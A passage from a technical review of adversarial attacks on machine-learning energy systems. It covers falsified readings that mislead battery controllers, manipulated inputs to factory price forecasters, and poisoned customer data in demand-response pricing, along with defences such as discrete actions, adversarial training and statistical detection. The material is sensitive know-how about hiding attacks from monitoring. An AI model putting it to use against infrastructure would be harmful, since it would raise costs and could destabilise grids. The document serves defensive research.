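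A CUSUM test, which adds up small excesses over time, would suit this pattern better than a fixed limit. The average hourly jump in temperature rose by 0.34 °C. For illustration, if the test compared each jump with the normal average and had an allowance of 0.17 °C, its running sum would grow by about 0.17 °C an hour and pass a threshold of 5 °C after about 30 hours. Real temperatures also jump more in some weeks than in others, so the operator would need a separate normal average for each season.

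### Comparing whole sets of readings

To find out whether the altered readings looked plausible as a group, Broda-Milian and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. This test measures whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. It starts with a similarity score k for any two observations a and b:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² ÷ 2σ²)

The score is 1 if the observations are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. With x for the original observations and y for the altered ones, the test then compares three averages:

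MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the average similarity is 0.8 both for pairs within each set and for mixed pairs, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.8 = 0. If mixed pairs average only 0.7, the result is 0.2, and the sets differ. Because each observation contains all 31 readings, the test can detect unusual values and unusual combinations, such as strong sunlight at a cold hour.

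Even two samples from the same source differ a little by chance. The test therefore regroups the data at random 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of regroupings in which the two sets differ at least as much as the original sets. A low p-value, conventionally below 0.05, means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

The test gave false alarms on clean data because temperature, sunlight and consumption change with the seasons. January and July data, for example, do come from different distributions, even when nobody has altered them. Comparing neighbouring months, weeks or days often gave false alarms too, as did comparing odd hours with even ones. Broda-Milian and colleagues solved this by randomly assigning 12 hours of each day to one set and 12 to the other, so that both sets covered the same days and seasons. They repeated the split 100 times to learn how much clean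 data normally vary.

The best-hidden attack passed by this standard. Its MMD was 0.00023, lower than in any of the 100 clean comparisons, and its p-value was 0.39. Larger alterations to the same controller's readings gave p-values below 0.005. The low MMD is weaker evidence that the attack was well hidden than it looks, because the clean comparisons used sets half as large, and smaller sets differ more by chance. The p-value doesn't have this problem, and it also gives no reason to suspect an attack.

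Broda-Milian and colleagues got the opposite result when they applied the same test to the jumps, with an MMD of 0.0035 and a p-value of 0. The altered readings were plausible individually and as a collection, but not as a sequence.

This result is encouraging for detection, but with large reservations. The test used the original readings for the same hours, which no operator has. An operator would have to compare this winter with last winter, and a new electric car or a mild January could make the two differ without any attack. The test also works on large sets of readings, but a few false ones at the right moment might be enough to cause a spike in demand. Broda-Milian and colleagues left detecting individual false readings to later research and warned that operators may ignore a detector that raises many false alarms.

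An aggregator might avoid the seasonal problem by comparing neighbouring homes over the same days, since they share the same weather. This would work only if the attacker had left some homes' readings unaltered. Households also have different habits, so consumption would be harder to compare than temperature or price.

### Twenty actions instead of a continuous range

Choosing which actions the controller can take was the easiest defence. Broda-Milian and colleagues applied the best-hidden attack to three controllers, including a version of PPO with a continuous action range, which let them separate the effect of the training method from that of the action range. The table shows how much each measure rose.

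| Increase under attack | PPO, 20 actions | PPO, continuous | SAC, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 0.025 | 0.104 | 0.085 |
| Daily peak | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.273 |
| Ramping | 0.142 | 0.156 | 0.123 |

With PPO, fixed actions reduced the extra consumption by about three-quarters. If the battery normally saves 12%, the attack removed about a fifth of the 20-action controller's saving and about 70% of the SAC controller's. Fixed actions gave no such advantage for ramping, where SAC did slightly better.

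One possible reason is that a continuous controller has a single output that can move gradually across zero, from charging to discharging. A controller with fixed actions scores all 20 and picks the highest, so an attacker has to raise the score of a discharging action above that of every charging action. The experiments show the difference in robustness but don't establish this explanation.

The defence barely reduced performance in normal operation, as the 20-action controller performed almost as well as SAC after the same amount of training. Performance fell noticeably with fewer than 10 actions and stopped improving at around 20. The comparison between the two PPO versions doesn't isolate the effect of the action range, because the continuous one also needed 80 times as many training runs and a different reward to reach a similar result. Broda-Milian recommends repeating the experiment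 in other control tasks, but still thinks fixed actions should be the default for learned controllers of physical systems.

Fixed actions also helped against a black-box attacker who had only the controller's past readings and actions. To cancel the battery's benefit, this attacker had to alter readings by up to about 13% of their range with the 20-action controller, but only 5–6% with controllers that used continuous actions. Statistical methods could already detect alterations above 3% in CityLearn, so fixed actions make such an attack easier to detect.

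### Training against a learned adversary

The second defence, alternating training with a learned adversary (ATLA), is a form of adversarial training. The ordinary form works less well for reinforcement learning than for forecasters. A wrong forecast is always an error, but a wrong action may cost almost nothing, as the first two attacks showed. Disturbing the inputs during training can also stop a controller from learning at all. ATLA instead uses a second learner that looks for the alterations that cost the controller the most reward over time:

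1. The controller trains on clean readings.
2. Its policy is then held fixed while the adversary trains. The adversary alters the readings within set limits, and its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed.
3. The adversary is held fixed while the controller trains on the altered readings.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, so that the controller doesn't merely adapt to one set of tricks.

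The controller tries to do well even in the worst case that the limits allow. For a fixed policy π, the value of a situation s in that case is:

V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σ π(a | s̃) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [R + γV(s′)]

The controller picks its action a based on the false reading s̃, but the next situation s′ and the reward R depend on the true situation s. B(s) is the set of false readings the adversary may use. The factor γ is the one from Wang and Zhang's table. The two sums run over the possible actions and next situations.

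Setting the limits was difficult. Broda-Milian first based them on the largest hourly jumps in clean data, which let the adversary change the price by 90% of its range and the temperature by 26%. The controller learned never to use the battery, so false readings could not make it do worse, but it was useless. With limits of 52% for the price and 16% for the temperature, it learned a useful policy. When Broda-Milian halved those limits, the adversary became too weak to affect the controller, so the controller learned nothing from training against it.

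The training schedule also mattered. The controller needed about 100 runs per turn, rather than 20, to adapt before the adversary changed. The best result came when the controller began against an untrained adversary, whose alterations were random.

ATLA nearly eliminated the harm from a learned adversary that the controller had not faced in training. It also reduced the harm from every other attack tested, although it did not make the controller's actions much harder to change.

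| Share of actions changed | Normal training | ATLA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that changes the action, no particular aim | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Best-hidden attack | 39.0% | 44.7% |
| Attack that forces the worst action | 100% | 93.4% |

The best-hidden attack changed more of the ATLA controller's actions, but the changes did less damage. This may be because the ATLA controller relied more on the time and date, which the adversary could not alter in training, and less on the battery's charge and the house's consumption. Anyone using this defence would therefore need to secure the controller's clock.

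Without an attack, the ATLA controller did worse than the conventional one on electricity consumption, cost, peaks and ramping. During attacks it did better on cost, peaks and ramping, but it still used more electricity when both controllers faced the attacks that merely changed the action. The defence raised consumption more than those attacks did.

Whether ATLA is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If it raised a household's costs by 2% on normal days and lowered them by 6% during an attack, it would save money only if the household was under attack more than a quarter of the time. Broda-Milian and colleagues don't recommend it for homes against attackers who know the controller's parameters. They think it could make sense for a hydroelectric plant or a large storage site, where a single failure might affect the grid. The case for ATLA is stronger against the attacker who had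 only past readings and actions, where it cut the rise in consumption by more than half.

ATLA failed with the SAC controller, whose learning collapsed under the limits that had worked for PPO. Broda-Milian stopped after a few attempts, so better settings may exist. *Enhancing Cyber-Resilience in Integrated Energy System Scheduling with Demand Response* (2023) had instead modified SAC itself to include an adversary, in a simulated scheduler that coordinates flexible use of electricity, gas and heat. This suggests that SAC can be combined with adversarial training, but only by using a special algorithm, whereas engineers can add ATLA to standard ones.

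### Tests on other controllers in 2025 and 2026

CityLearn can show what happens to one house, but not to the grid. Its prices come from records and don't respond to demand, and its grid has unlimited capacity, so no false reading can cause a blackout. The controller was also tested on the same year of data it was trained on. In a winter it wasn't trained on, it might be easier to mislead, or it might perform worse whether or not it is attacked.

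More recent work has studied controllers more directly involved in running the grid, though most of them don't respond to prices. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) simulated attacks on a learned controller that keeps voltage and frequency stable in a small independent network. Subtle changes significantly worsened its performance without triggering conventional monitoring. Large false readings hid the state of the network from the controller but were easier for operators to detect. CityLearn showed the same trade-off between damage and visibility, but the consequences are more serious here because coordinated attacks briefly destabilised the simulated voltage and frequency.

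*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) applies adversarial training to a learned voltage controller, with the same kind of adversary, which can change what the controller reads, within limits, but not the true state of the network. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) trains wind-farm controllers together with adversaries that produce sensor errors, and compares three ways of doing so. It argues for a learned adversary because random noise can miss the more dangerous errors and so hide the real risk. The CityLearn results with random errors support this.

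## Manipulated price forecasts in factory scheduling

A factory's controller can rely less on learning than the CityLearn batteries did, with a learned model forecasting the prices and an ordinary optimiser setting the schedule. The factory needs the forecast because large buyers commit to their consumption before the auction sets the price, as Cramer explains in *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management*. Kortmann and Cramer simulated how much money a factory would lose if someone altered the forecaster's inputs.

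### A November of altered inputs

Kortmann and Cramer used German prices from 2023 and 2024 and held out November 2024 for testing. The training data included December 2024, which a real forecaster could not have seen in November, so the unaltered forecasts may be slightly more accurate than those a factory would get in practice. The mean squared error was 0.11 in both the training data and the test month, which suggests that the network had not simply memorised past prices.

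The alterations changed only the trained network's inputs, mostly the solar and onshore wind forecasts. Kortmann and Cramer compared two kinds of alteration. One pushed the price forecast as far as possible from the original, often by raising or lowering it for the whole day. The other pushed it towards an inverted version of the original, in which cheap hours looked expensive and vice versa.

The optimiser then chose the plant's power for each of the 24 hours so that the forecast cost was as low as possible. It had to respect four limits:

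- Power stays between a minimum and a maximum load.
- The day's output equals that of a plant running at normal power all day.
- Power can change only by a set amount from one hour to the next.
- A tank of finished product supplies customers at a constant rate. It can't overflow or run dry, and it starts and ends the day half full.

Kortmann and Cramer calculated the bill for each schedule from the true auction prices and compared it with the bill for constant output.

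### Why a large forecast error can be harmless

Suppose a plant must run in two of four hours, using one megawatt-hour in each, and the true prices are 40, 60, 90 and 110 euros per megawatt-hour. With a correct forecast, it picks the first two hours and pays 100 euros. If every forecast price is 30 euros too high, the plant picks the same two hours and still pays 100, because the bill depends on the true prices. If the forecast reverses the price order, the plant picks the last two hours and pays 200. Running at half power through all four hours would have cost 150, so the reversed forecast makes the plant pay more than if it had ignored prices.

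| Forecast prices (euros) | Average error | Hours chosen | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 90, 110 | 0 | first and second | 100 |
| 70, 90, 120, 140 | 30 | first and second | 100 |
| 40, 76, 74, 110 | 8 | first and third | 130 |
| 76, 75, 74, 73 | 26 | third and fourth | 200 |

The nearly flat forecast of 76, 75, 74 and 73 doubles the cost, even though it is closer to the true prices on average than the forecast that is 30 euros too high.

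Kortmann and Cramer explain this with the geometry of linear programmes, which are optimisation problems whose costs and limits are all straight-line relationships. The schedules that respect the limits form a many-sided solid, and if there is a single cheapest schedule, it lies at a corner. A false forecast can change only which corner looks cheapest, and only if it shifts prices far enough. In the example, the more expensive of the two chosen hours costs 60 euros and the cheaper of the two rejected ones costs 90. As long as every forecast price is off by less than 15 euros, half the gap between them, the plant will choose correctly.

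Multiplying all the prices by the same positive number never changes the best corner, as Kortmann and Cramer point out. Adding the same amount to all of them is harmless under a further condition, which Mukherjee and Panda (2026) set out in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*: the plant must have to buy a fixed amount of energy E. If p(t) is the price in hour t, x(t) the energy the plant uses and k the error, then

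Σ [p(t) + k] × x(t) = Σ p(t) × x(t) + k × E

If a forecast is wrong by the same amount k in every hour and every schedule uses the same total energy E, the error changes the expected cost of every schedule by k × E, so the cheapest one stays the cheapest. The price level matters slightly for a plant that is less efficient at some loads, because its total energy use depends on the schedule. It also matters slightly for a battery, which loses some energy in each cycle. If a battery returns 90% of the energy it takes in, a uniform error of 30 euros per megawatt-hour changes the expected profit on each megawatt-hour charged by only 3 euros.

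Mukherjee and Panda also derive an upper limit on the loss from a false forecast. They do so for a battery, but for a factory it has the same form. With e(t) as the forecast error, x̂(t) as the chosen schedule and x*(t) as the best one,

extra cost ≤ Σ |e(t)| × |x̂(t) − x*(t)|

For the forecast of 40, 76, 74 and 110, the schedule is wrong for two of the hours and the forecast is off by 16 euros in each, so the loss can't exceed 32 euros. The actual loss is 30 euros. Small forecast errors lose little money because they can swap only hours whose true prices are close together.

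The simulations fit this account. Alterations that pushed the forecast as far as possible from the original caused two to three times as much forecast error as those that inverted the day's price pattern, but they cost the plants much less. Kortmann and Cramer also found that the largest alterations changed about 45% of the variables that define the best corner for a plant with 50% spare capacity, compared with 5% for a plant with 5% spare capacity.

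### What four plants lost

Kortmann and Cramer then set the limits to imitate four real types of plant, which all use electric current to drive a chemical reaction. The copper plant can vary its load between zero and about 10% above normal, with unlimited storage. The chlor-alkali plant, which makes chlorine, can store only three hours of output. The aluminium plant can raise or lower its load by 25% and store a day's output. The hydrogen plant can also raise its load by 25%, store almost a day's output and shut down completely.

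The table gives simulated costs for November 2024, with alterations that inverted the daily price pattern. "Hard to notice" means alterations to the inputs of up to about a tenth of their standard deviation, a measure of how much they normally vary. The largest alterations were five times that size.

| Plant | Bill at constant output | Normal saving | Extra cost, hard to notice | Extra cost, largest |
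|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €1,233,000 | €81,000 (6.6%) | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlor-alkali | €193,000 | €9,000 (4.7%) | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €7,412,000 | €305,000 (4.1%) | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €8,235,000 | €896,000 (10.9%) | €40,900 | €785,500 |

When the alterations were hard to notice, the four plants kept between about 93% (chlor-alkali) and 96% (copper) of their normal savings. Their losses in euros differed mostly because of plant size. The hydrogen plant draws 100 megawatts and the chlor-alkali plant little more than two, but per megawatt of normal load, all four lost between about 190 and 410 euros in the month.

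Under the largest alterations, the copper, chlor-alkali and hydrogen plants lost between 75% and 89% of their savings. The aluminium plant lost all of its savings and paid about 96,500 euros more than it would have at constant output. Under the other kind of alteration, all four plants kept nearly all of their savings when the changes were hard to notice, and more than 60% when they were largest.

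Making the alterations five times as large raised the extra cost by a factor of 13 to 24. The upper limit on losses suggests that the cost grew faster than the alterations because a larger error swaps more pairs of hours, and those pairs have larger price differences. An operator who can reliably catch large alterations therefore removes most of the possible loss, even if small ones get through.

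The hydrogen plant must be either running or shut down, so its scheduling problem needs on-off variables that a plain linear programme doesn't allow. At the largest alterations, more than 10% of these variables changed when the forecast inverted the day's price pattern, and about 7% changed with the other kind of alteration. The pattern resembled that in the simpler plants, and Kortmann and Cramer found no sign that on-off decisions made the plant more vulnerable.

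### Spare capacity and season

Flexible plants can save more by responding to prices, but they can also lose more when the price forecast is manipulated. Kortmann and Cramer tested this on a hypothetical one-megawatt plant with three hours of storage. In normal operation, the plant saved 3.2% of its electricity costs with 5% spare capacity and 8.3% with 50%. Under the largest alterations that inverted the forecast, the plant with 50% spare capacity lost its entire advantage over constant output, and more flexible plants had higher costs than less flexible ones because they followed the false forecast more closely.

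However, the loss as a share of the normal saving was almost the same at every level of flexibility until the alterations were much larger than those Kortmann and Cramer considered hard to notice. A company deciding whether to invest in more flexible equipment can therefore expect small alterations to reduce the saving by only a few per cent.

The season made more difference. For each month of 2024, Kortmann and Cramer retrained the forecaster on the other months and repeated the test with 50% spare capacity. Normal savings were higher in summer, and some remained even with the largest alterations. In winter, savings were lower and the largest alterations reduced them to around zero. Summer prices follow solar generation so closely that false inputs could not easily reverse the forecast's daily pattern of high and low prices. The losses in the table come from November, when plants are more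 exposed, so multiplying them by twelve would estimate annual losses poorly.

### How much weight the 90% can bear

Kortmann and Cramer simulated a white-box attacker, which has full knowledge of the forecaster, and they expect attacks without that knowledge to be weaker. The result is reassuring in this respect, because the plants kept most of their savings even against the better-informed attacker.

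The limit for "hard to notice" is less reliable. Kortmann and Cramer set it by eye, comparing graphs of altered and unaltered inputs, and the graphs they show cover a single day, 29 November 2024. A person looking at such a graph would probably see the largest alterations, which cause obvious jumps in the wind forecast. But many scheduling systems run without anyone looking at the inputs, so even the largest alterations might go unnoticed until someone examined the bill. The relevant figure for the aluminium plant would then be 401,500 euros a month, not 16,800. Software might also catch changes too small for a person to see, which would lower the possible loss.

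Kortmann and Cramer expect better-aimed attacks to do more harm than the fairly simple ones they tried. Melendez and Matamala-Aguayo (2025) support this in *Adversarial attacks in demand-side electricity markets*, where they use linear optimisation theory to describe changes to other market participants' data that escape detection and still significantly harm those participants' operations. The 90% figure therefore applies only to the two kinds of alteration tested and isn't a guaranteed minimum.

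In the earlier paper *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management*, Cramer compared a chlorine plant with a grid-scale battery and found considerable financial losses, particularly for the battery. One likely reason is that the plant has to buy most of its electricity at some point in the day whatever the forecast, while a battery earns only from price differences, and a manipulated forecast can make it buy when prices are high and sell when they are low.

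In *Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage*, Cramer (2024) then simulated a 1,200-kilowatt-hour battery on every day of 2019. This time the attacker knew neither the forecasting model nor the optimiser. The attacker's alterations affected forecasts of residual load, the demand left over after wind and solar power. On 1 July, for example, small alterations made the battery recharge between six and seven in the morning, when the price peaked. With two neural-network forecasters, profits fell quickly and turned into losses as the alterations grew.

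The battery and factory studies used different years, inputs and kinds of alteration, so their losses can't be compared directly, and the 90% figure for factories may not apply to battery storage.

Cramer also tested a simple regression forecaster. Its profits fell much more slowly under attack because most of its forecast was a fixed value that the inputs could not affect. But without an attack, it earned significantly less than the neural networks. A company could run such a regression alongside its network and investigate any day when the two disagree about which hours are cheap, although Cramer didn't test this.

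### Physical checks, and the danger of trimming forecasts

The simplest defence is to reject impossible inputs. In their experiment, Kortmann and Cramer removed any false solar output at night and set negative values for solar, wind and demand to zero, so the table shows the losses that remained after these checks. In some cases, setting negative solar values to zero removed a large part of the alterations that pushed the forecast as far as possible from the original.

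An operator can also compare the previous day's price, one of the network's inputs, with the auction result. A wind or solar forecast above the installed capacity must be wrong, and a second copy from another supplier would expose changes made on the way to the factory. Comparing copies would miss changes made at the forecast's source, because both copies would contain them. The largest alterations also produced jumps from one hour to the next, which the jump test described for battery readings might catch. Kortmann and Cramer consider automated detection promising, especially for large alterations.

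Applying limits to the finished price forecast is riskier. An operator who knows that prices never exceed a certain level might cut every higher forecast down to it. This always brings those forecasts closer to the true price, but Mukherjee and Panda show that it can make the decision worse. In one of their examples, a plant has to buy one unit of electricity in either of two periods, the true prices are 5 and 10, and the market's limit is 10. Forecasts of 12 and 17 are both 7 too high but lead to the right choice. After trimming, both forecasts are 10, so the optimiser may choose either period and the plant may pay twice as much as necessary.

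European auction prices seldom come near their legal maximum, so trimming forecasts to that level would rarely matter. Trimming would matter if a company set a tighter limit to guard against manipulation. The company could instead raise an alarm when a forecast passes the limit, which would preserve the order of the hours by price. Alternatively, Mukherjee and Panda suggest keeping the schedule based on the untrimmed forecast whenever that schedule is still among the cheapest at the trimmed prices.

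### Judging a forecast by the bill

A company can also measure forecast errors by what they cost. *Forecasting Electricity Prices*, a review, describes an index for this from a 2010 study of two electricity users, an industrial plant with its own generators and a municipal waterworks. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) gives the index as

(cost with the forecast − cost with the true prices) ÷ cost with the forecast

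The result is the share of the bill that forecast errors caused. In the four-hour example, this share is zero when every forecast price is 30 euros too high, and 50% when the forecast reverses the order of the prices. A factory can calculate it every afternoon, once the auction has published the true prices. By then the factory has committed to that day's purchases, but it can investigate before the next auction. A lasting rise would be a reason to inspect the inputs.

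The order of the hours can be measured directly too. In *When Forecast Accuracy Fails*, Falezza (2026) used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of periods:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ number of pairs

The rank correlation τ is 1 if a forecast puts all the prices in the right order and −1 if it completely reverses them. In simulated trading of a German battery on real prices from 2023 to 2025, a machine-learning forecast with a τ of 0.918 earned 99.2% of what perfect foresight would have earned. Copying the previous day's prices gave a τ of zero and earned 32.8%. Falezza estimated that better forecasts bring almost no further gain once τ exceeds about 0.85 to 0.95, or 0.95 to 0.99 with other ways of generating test forecasts. Ranking the five forecasts by average error gave the same order as ranking them by earnings, so these results don't show that average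 error always misleads.

τ is a weak measure of deliberate alterations because it counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. In the four-hour example, swapping the two cheapest hours gives a τ of 0.67 and costs nothing, since the plant runs in both anyway. Swapping the second- and third-cheapest hours also gives 0.67, but costs 30 euros. Distinguishing the two swaps requires a calculation that includes the plant's own limits.

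Decision-based tests also have limits. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026) warns that different forecasts can lead to the same battery trades, so a trading test may fail to distinguish a good forecast from a poor one. The result also depends on the equipment. A forecast that suits a one-hour battery may not suit a four-hour one, so a factory would have to repeat the test whenever it changed its tank or maximum load.

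Mukherjee and Panda tested five ways of training a forecaster from the start on the cost of its decisions, using simulated battery trading on 1,158 days of the Indian day-ahead market. A plain average of three statistical forecasts did better than all five, beating the best of them by about 0.7% of the profit available with perfect foresight. The test involved ordinary forecast errors rather than attacks, and another market might give a different result. Still, it suggests that a company can measure decision costs without giving up a conventional forecaster.

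### What adversarial training costs a forecaster

Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, tested two learned wind-power forecasters in simulation with real weather and production data. One predicted wind power for all of Germany from weather maps, and the other predicted the output of individual wind farms. The attacks changed the wind speeds given to the models by no more than about half a metre per second. Heinrich and colleagues then retrained both models entirely on altered data, generating it afresh at each training step to match the model's current weaknesses.

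| Model and training | Error, unaltered data | Error, altered data |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, ordinary | 5.24% | 46.18% |
| Germany, adversarial | 6.22% | 7.77% |
| Wind farms, ordinary | 12.90% | 15.30% |
| Wind farms, adversarial | 13.24% | 14.99% |

The errors are root-mean-square errors as a percentage of installed capacity. For the Germany-wide model, adversarial training removed nearly all the harm from attacks but made ordinary forecasts about a fifth less accurate. The wind-farm model was already fairly resistant to attack and gained little. If only forecast error matters, adversarial training is worthwhile for the Germany-wide model when it is under attack more than roughly 2.5% of the time. For the wind-farm model, the threshold is roughly a little over half the time, so the training is hard to justify.

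Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the Germany-wide model was more vulnerable because it takes far more numbers as input. Each of its maps has 8,500 points, while the wind-farm model uses a short series of wind speeds and past output. Random errors of the same maximum size barely affected either model, so a test with random noise would have missed the problem, as it would have with the CityLearn battery.

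An operator could also check a forecast against a simple estimate from a turbine's power curve, which gives its output at each wind speed. On a common turbine's curve, a change of half a metre per second should never alter output by more than 10% of capacity, so errors of 46% would be easy to see. Heinrich and colleagues suggest a related approach, adding up robust forecasts for individual wind farms to get a regional one, but they did not test whether it would be accurate enough.

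Kortmann and Cramer did not try adversarial training on their own price forecaster, but a solar study they cite found the same trade-off. For a factory, the benefit of adversarial training depends on where the attacker alters the data. A more robust wind model protects against false weather data, but if someone alters the finished wind forecast on its way to the factory, only a more robust price forecaster would help. Adversarial training of either model does not address backdoored forecasters.

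### Repairing the inputs instead

Newer work leaves the forecaster alone and tries to clean its inputs. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, argue that adversarial training can be expensive for large pre-trained forecasting models and may protect only against attacks like those used in training. They instead built a filter for the meter readings that feed an electricity-demand forecast. It works in four steps:

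1. The forecaster receives the older part of the recent readings and predicts the newer part, which the operator already has. A poor match is evidence of tampering, and the operator doesn't have to wait for the real future.
2. Six small learned models each examine a different kind of evidence, such as the time of day or the statistics of the forecast, and estimate the probability that someone has altered the readings. Suspicious readings go through extra tests, first after smoothing and then after the filter has split them into odd and even time steps.
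3. A seventh model combines the six estimates with the number of extra tests needed, and accepts or rejects the readings.
4. If it rejects them, the filter finds a similar stretch of clean readings from the same customer and uses it to decide how strongly to smooth the suspect ones. The forecaster can then continue with the repaired data.

The models learn together by reinforcement learning, from a reward of the form

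reward = α × accuracy gained − β × missed attack − γ × false alarm − δ × time spent

The four constants set how much each outcome counts, so an operator who must avoid false alarms could raise γ and accept more missed attacks. This training needs examples labelled as clean or altered, but the finished filter works without labels.

Shi and colleagues tested the filter on three sets of energy data with two kinds of alteration. The best version scored above 0.91 in every combination on the F1 measure, which combines the share of alarms that are genuine (P) with the share of altered readings caught (R):

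F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

If both shares are 91%, the score is 0.91. Repair reduced the error in the altered readings by up to 83%. Detection and repair together took 8 milliseconds on average. A factory that plans once a day doesn't need that speed and could have a person review every rejected input before the auction.

These tests used demand forecasts and did not include scheduling a factory from the repaired data. Shi and colleagues measured repair by the average error between the repaired and clean readings, a kind of measure that can mislead a factory. Smoothing could also flatten a genuine peak and hide the difference between a cheap hour and an expensive one. To find out whether the filter protects a plant's savings, a researcher would have to run the repaired inputs through the price forecaster and the scheduling problem, then compare the bills.

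## Poisoned customer data in programmes that learn to set prices

Some utilities and aggregators learn how much to charge or pay from their customers' past responses, so false responses lead them to send out bad prices. A home controller that follows such a price is working as it should. Checking the signature or comparing prices doesn't help, because the price is genuine and matches the one on the bill. The few studies of this problem rely on simulation or mathematical proof.

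### How an aggregator learns what to pay

*Causative Cyberattacks on Online Learning-based Automated Demand Response Systems* (Acharya, Dvorkin and Karri, 2021) studies programmes that pay customers to cut their electricity use during short periods called events. The aggregator promises the utility a certain reduction, then offers all its customers the same payment for each kilowatt-hour they don't use. It owes a penalty if the payment is too low to achieve the promised reduction, and overspends if the payment is higher than necessary.

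The right payment depends on how customers weigh money against discomfort. In the model, each additional kilowatt that a customer gives up causes more discomfort than the one before. When the payment is λ, the customer chooses the reduction x that minimises

½ × c × x² + d × x − λ × x

where c and d describe that customer's discomfort. The minimum lies where one more kilowatt would cause as much discomfort as it earns, at c × x + d = λ. The best reduction therefore follows a straight line:

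x = b × λ + a

The slope b, equal to 1 ÷ c, is the customer's price sensitivity, and a is a fixed part that does not depend on the payment. The aggregator can't observe discomfort. It sees only the payments it offered and the reductions that came back, which vary from event to event for reasons unrelated to money. It estimates the line from those records:

b = [average of (λ × x) − average λ × average x] ÷ [average of λ² − (average λ)²]

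a = average x − b × average λ

A customer who cut 10 kilowatts at a payment of 1 dollar and 20 kilowatts at 2 dollars has a slope of 10 kilowatts per dollar and no fixed part. If the records show cuts of 2 and 4 kilowatts instead, the estimated slope is 2 kilowatts per dollar.

Repeating the full calculation for every customer after every event takes a lot of computing in a large programme, so an aggregator can adjust the old estimate instead:

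new b = old b − η × (predicted x − reported x) × λ

Here η sets how fast the programme learns. With a slope of 10 and a payment of 1.50 dollars, the aggregator predicts a cut of 15 kilowatts. If η is 0.05, a false report of 3 kilowatts lowers the slope to 9.1, and further false reports lower it more.

Finally, the aggregator chooses the payment for the next event. Acharya and colleagues include the penalty, the aggregator's revenue and the customers' discomfort in this step, but at its core is the payment at which the predicted reductions add up to the promised amount D:

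λ = (D − sum of all a) ÷ (sum of all b)

Suppose five customers have slopes of 10, 10, 11, 9 and 10 and no fixed parts, and the aggregator has promised 75 kilowatts. The slopes add up to 50, so it offers 1.50 dollars. If false records change one of the 10s to a 2, the sum falls to 42 and the offer rises to 1.79 dollars. The four honest customers then cut 71.4 kilowatts and the fifth reports 3.6, for a total of 75. The utility gets what the aggregator promised, and the only unusual result is the cost, which is 134 dollars an hour instead of 112.50.

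The customer with the false records earns about 6 dollars an hour instead of 22.50, while the other four earn more than before. A single customer therefore has little to gain from false records, but a group might benefit, as might someone who wants to make the programme expensive.

### A 5% shift over 65 events

Acharya and colleagues tested the idea on data from just over 20 demand response events at a New York University building, which takes part in a programme run by the local utility, Consolidated Edison. They divided the building's reductions at random among 50 simulated customers, each of whom cut between 5 and 50 kilowatts for payments of 1 to 2 dollars per kilowatt-hour.

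In the simulation, false responses from about 30% of the customers lowered the learned price sensitivity by 5% over 65 events. Payments rose, although customers delivered the same total reduction as in normal operation. By the simplified formula above, a 5% lower slope raises the payment by about 5.3%, so an aggregator that normally pays 6,000 dollars per event would pay a little over 300 dollars more. Acharya and colleagues point out that higher payments might also lead the aggregator to cancel an event, in which case honest customers would earn nothing.

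The number of events matters as much as the number of customers. A programme that called 20 events a year would take more than three years to reach 65 events. The shift could have happened faster if the total reduction had been allowed to miss its target, but a visible shortfall might have alerted the aggregator. Comparing promised and delivered totals therefore has some value because it slowed the shift, even though it did not expose the false responses.

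Neither figure transfers easily to a real programme. The data for all 50 customers came from one building's records, so the customers varied less than a mix of homes, shops and offices would. The simulated attacker also knew a lot about the aggregator's model. Over 65 real events, some customers would move out or buy new equipment, which could hide a 5% shift or cancel it out.

An aggregator that tracked the total reduction per dollar offered would have seen it fall, but customers who grow tired of taking part, like those simulated in *Towards Affordable Energy*, produce the same decline. Individual records give better evidence. If the affected 30% of customers account for 30% of the programme's price sensitivity, a 5% drop in the total means that their own sensitivity fell by about a sixth.

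A customer who should cut 15 kilowatts, and whose response normally varies by about 5 kilowatts in either direction, could report a sixth less, or 12.5 kilowatts, without looking unusual at any one event. Averaged over 16 events, the normal variation shrinks to 5 ÷ √16, or 1.25 kilowatts, and the 2.5-kilowatt shortfall is twice that. Over 64 events, the shortfall is four times the normal variation. A test that adds up evidence, such as CUSUM, could therefore flag the customer well before the end. It would have to compare the reports with a slope from an earlier, trusted period, because the false reports would lower a slope that keeps updating.

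Even a confirmed drift doesn't prove that anyone falsified data. Customers who deliberately cut their consumption less to raise the payment would teach the aggregator the same slope with accurate meter readings. Securing the meters would not prevent that, so the aggregator would have to treat it as a market problem, for example by limiting how far one group's responses can move the payment.

Fixed payments would prevent this kind of poisoning by removing the learning it targets. Acharya and colleagues note that most programmes still vary their payments because both sides gain more that way.

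### One false payment offer and the grid's frequency

In a separate test, Acharya and colleagues did not change the learned slopes but altered a single payment offer on its way to the customers. This input manipulation was meant to disturb the grid rather than raise costs. The test used a model of the university's microgrid, a local network with 13.4 megawatts of generation that can run separately from the city's grid. The event lasted from 11:00 to 15:00.

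Cutting the offer to a quarter made the customers' reduction in demand about 3.8% smaller, and multiplying it by 50 made the reduction about 21.5% larger. In the second case, demand dropped to 7.68 megawatts when the event began and jumped to 10.8 megawatts when it ended. Generators can't adjust instantly to such changes, so a sudden drop in demand raises the grid's frequency and a sudden jump lowers it.

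| Simulated moment | Frequency relative to normal | On a 60-hertz grid | Protective limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the event | 1.018 | 61.1 Hz | 60.5 Hz |
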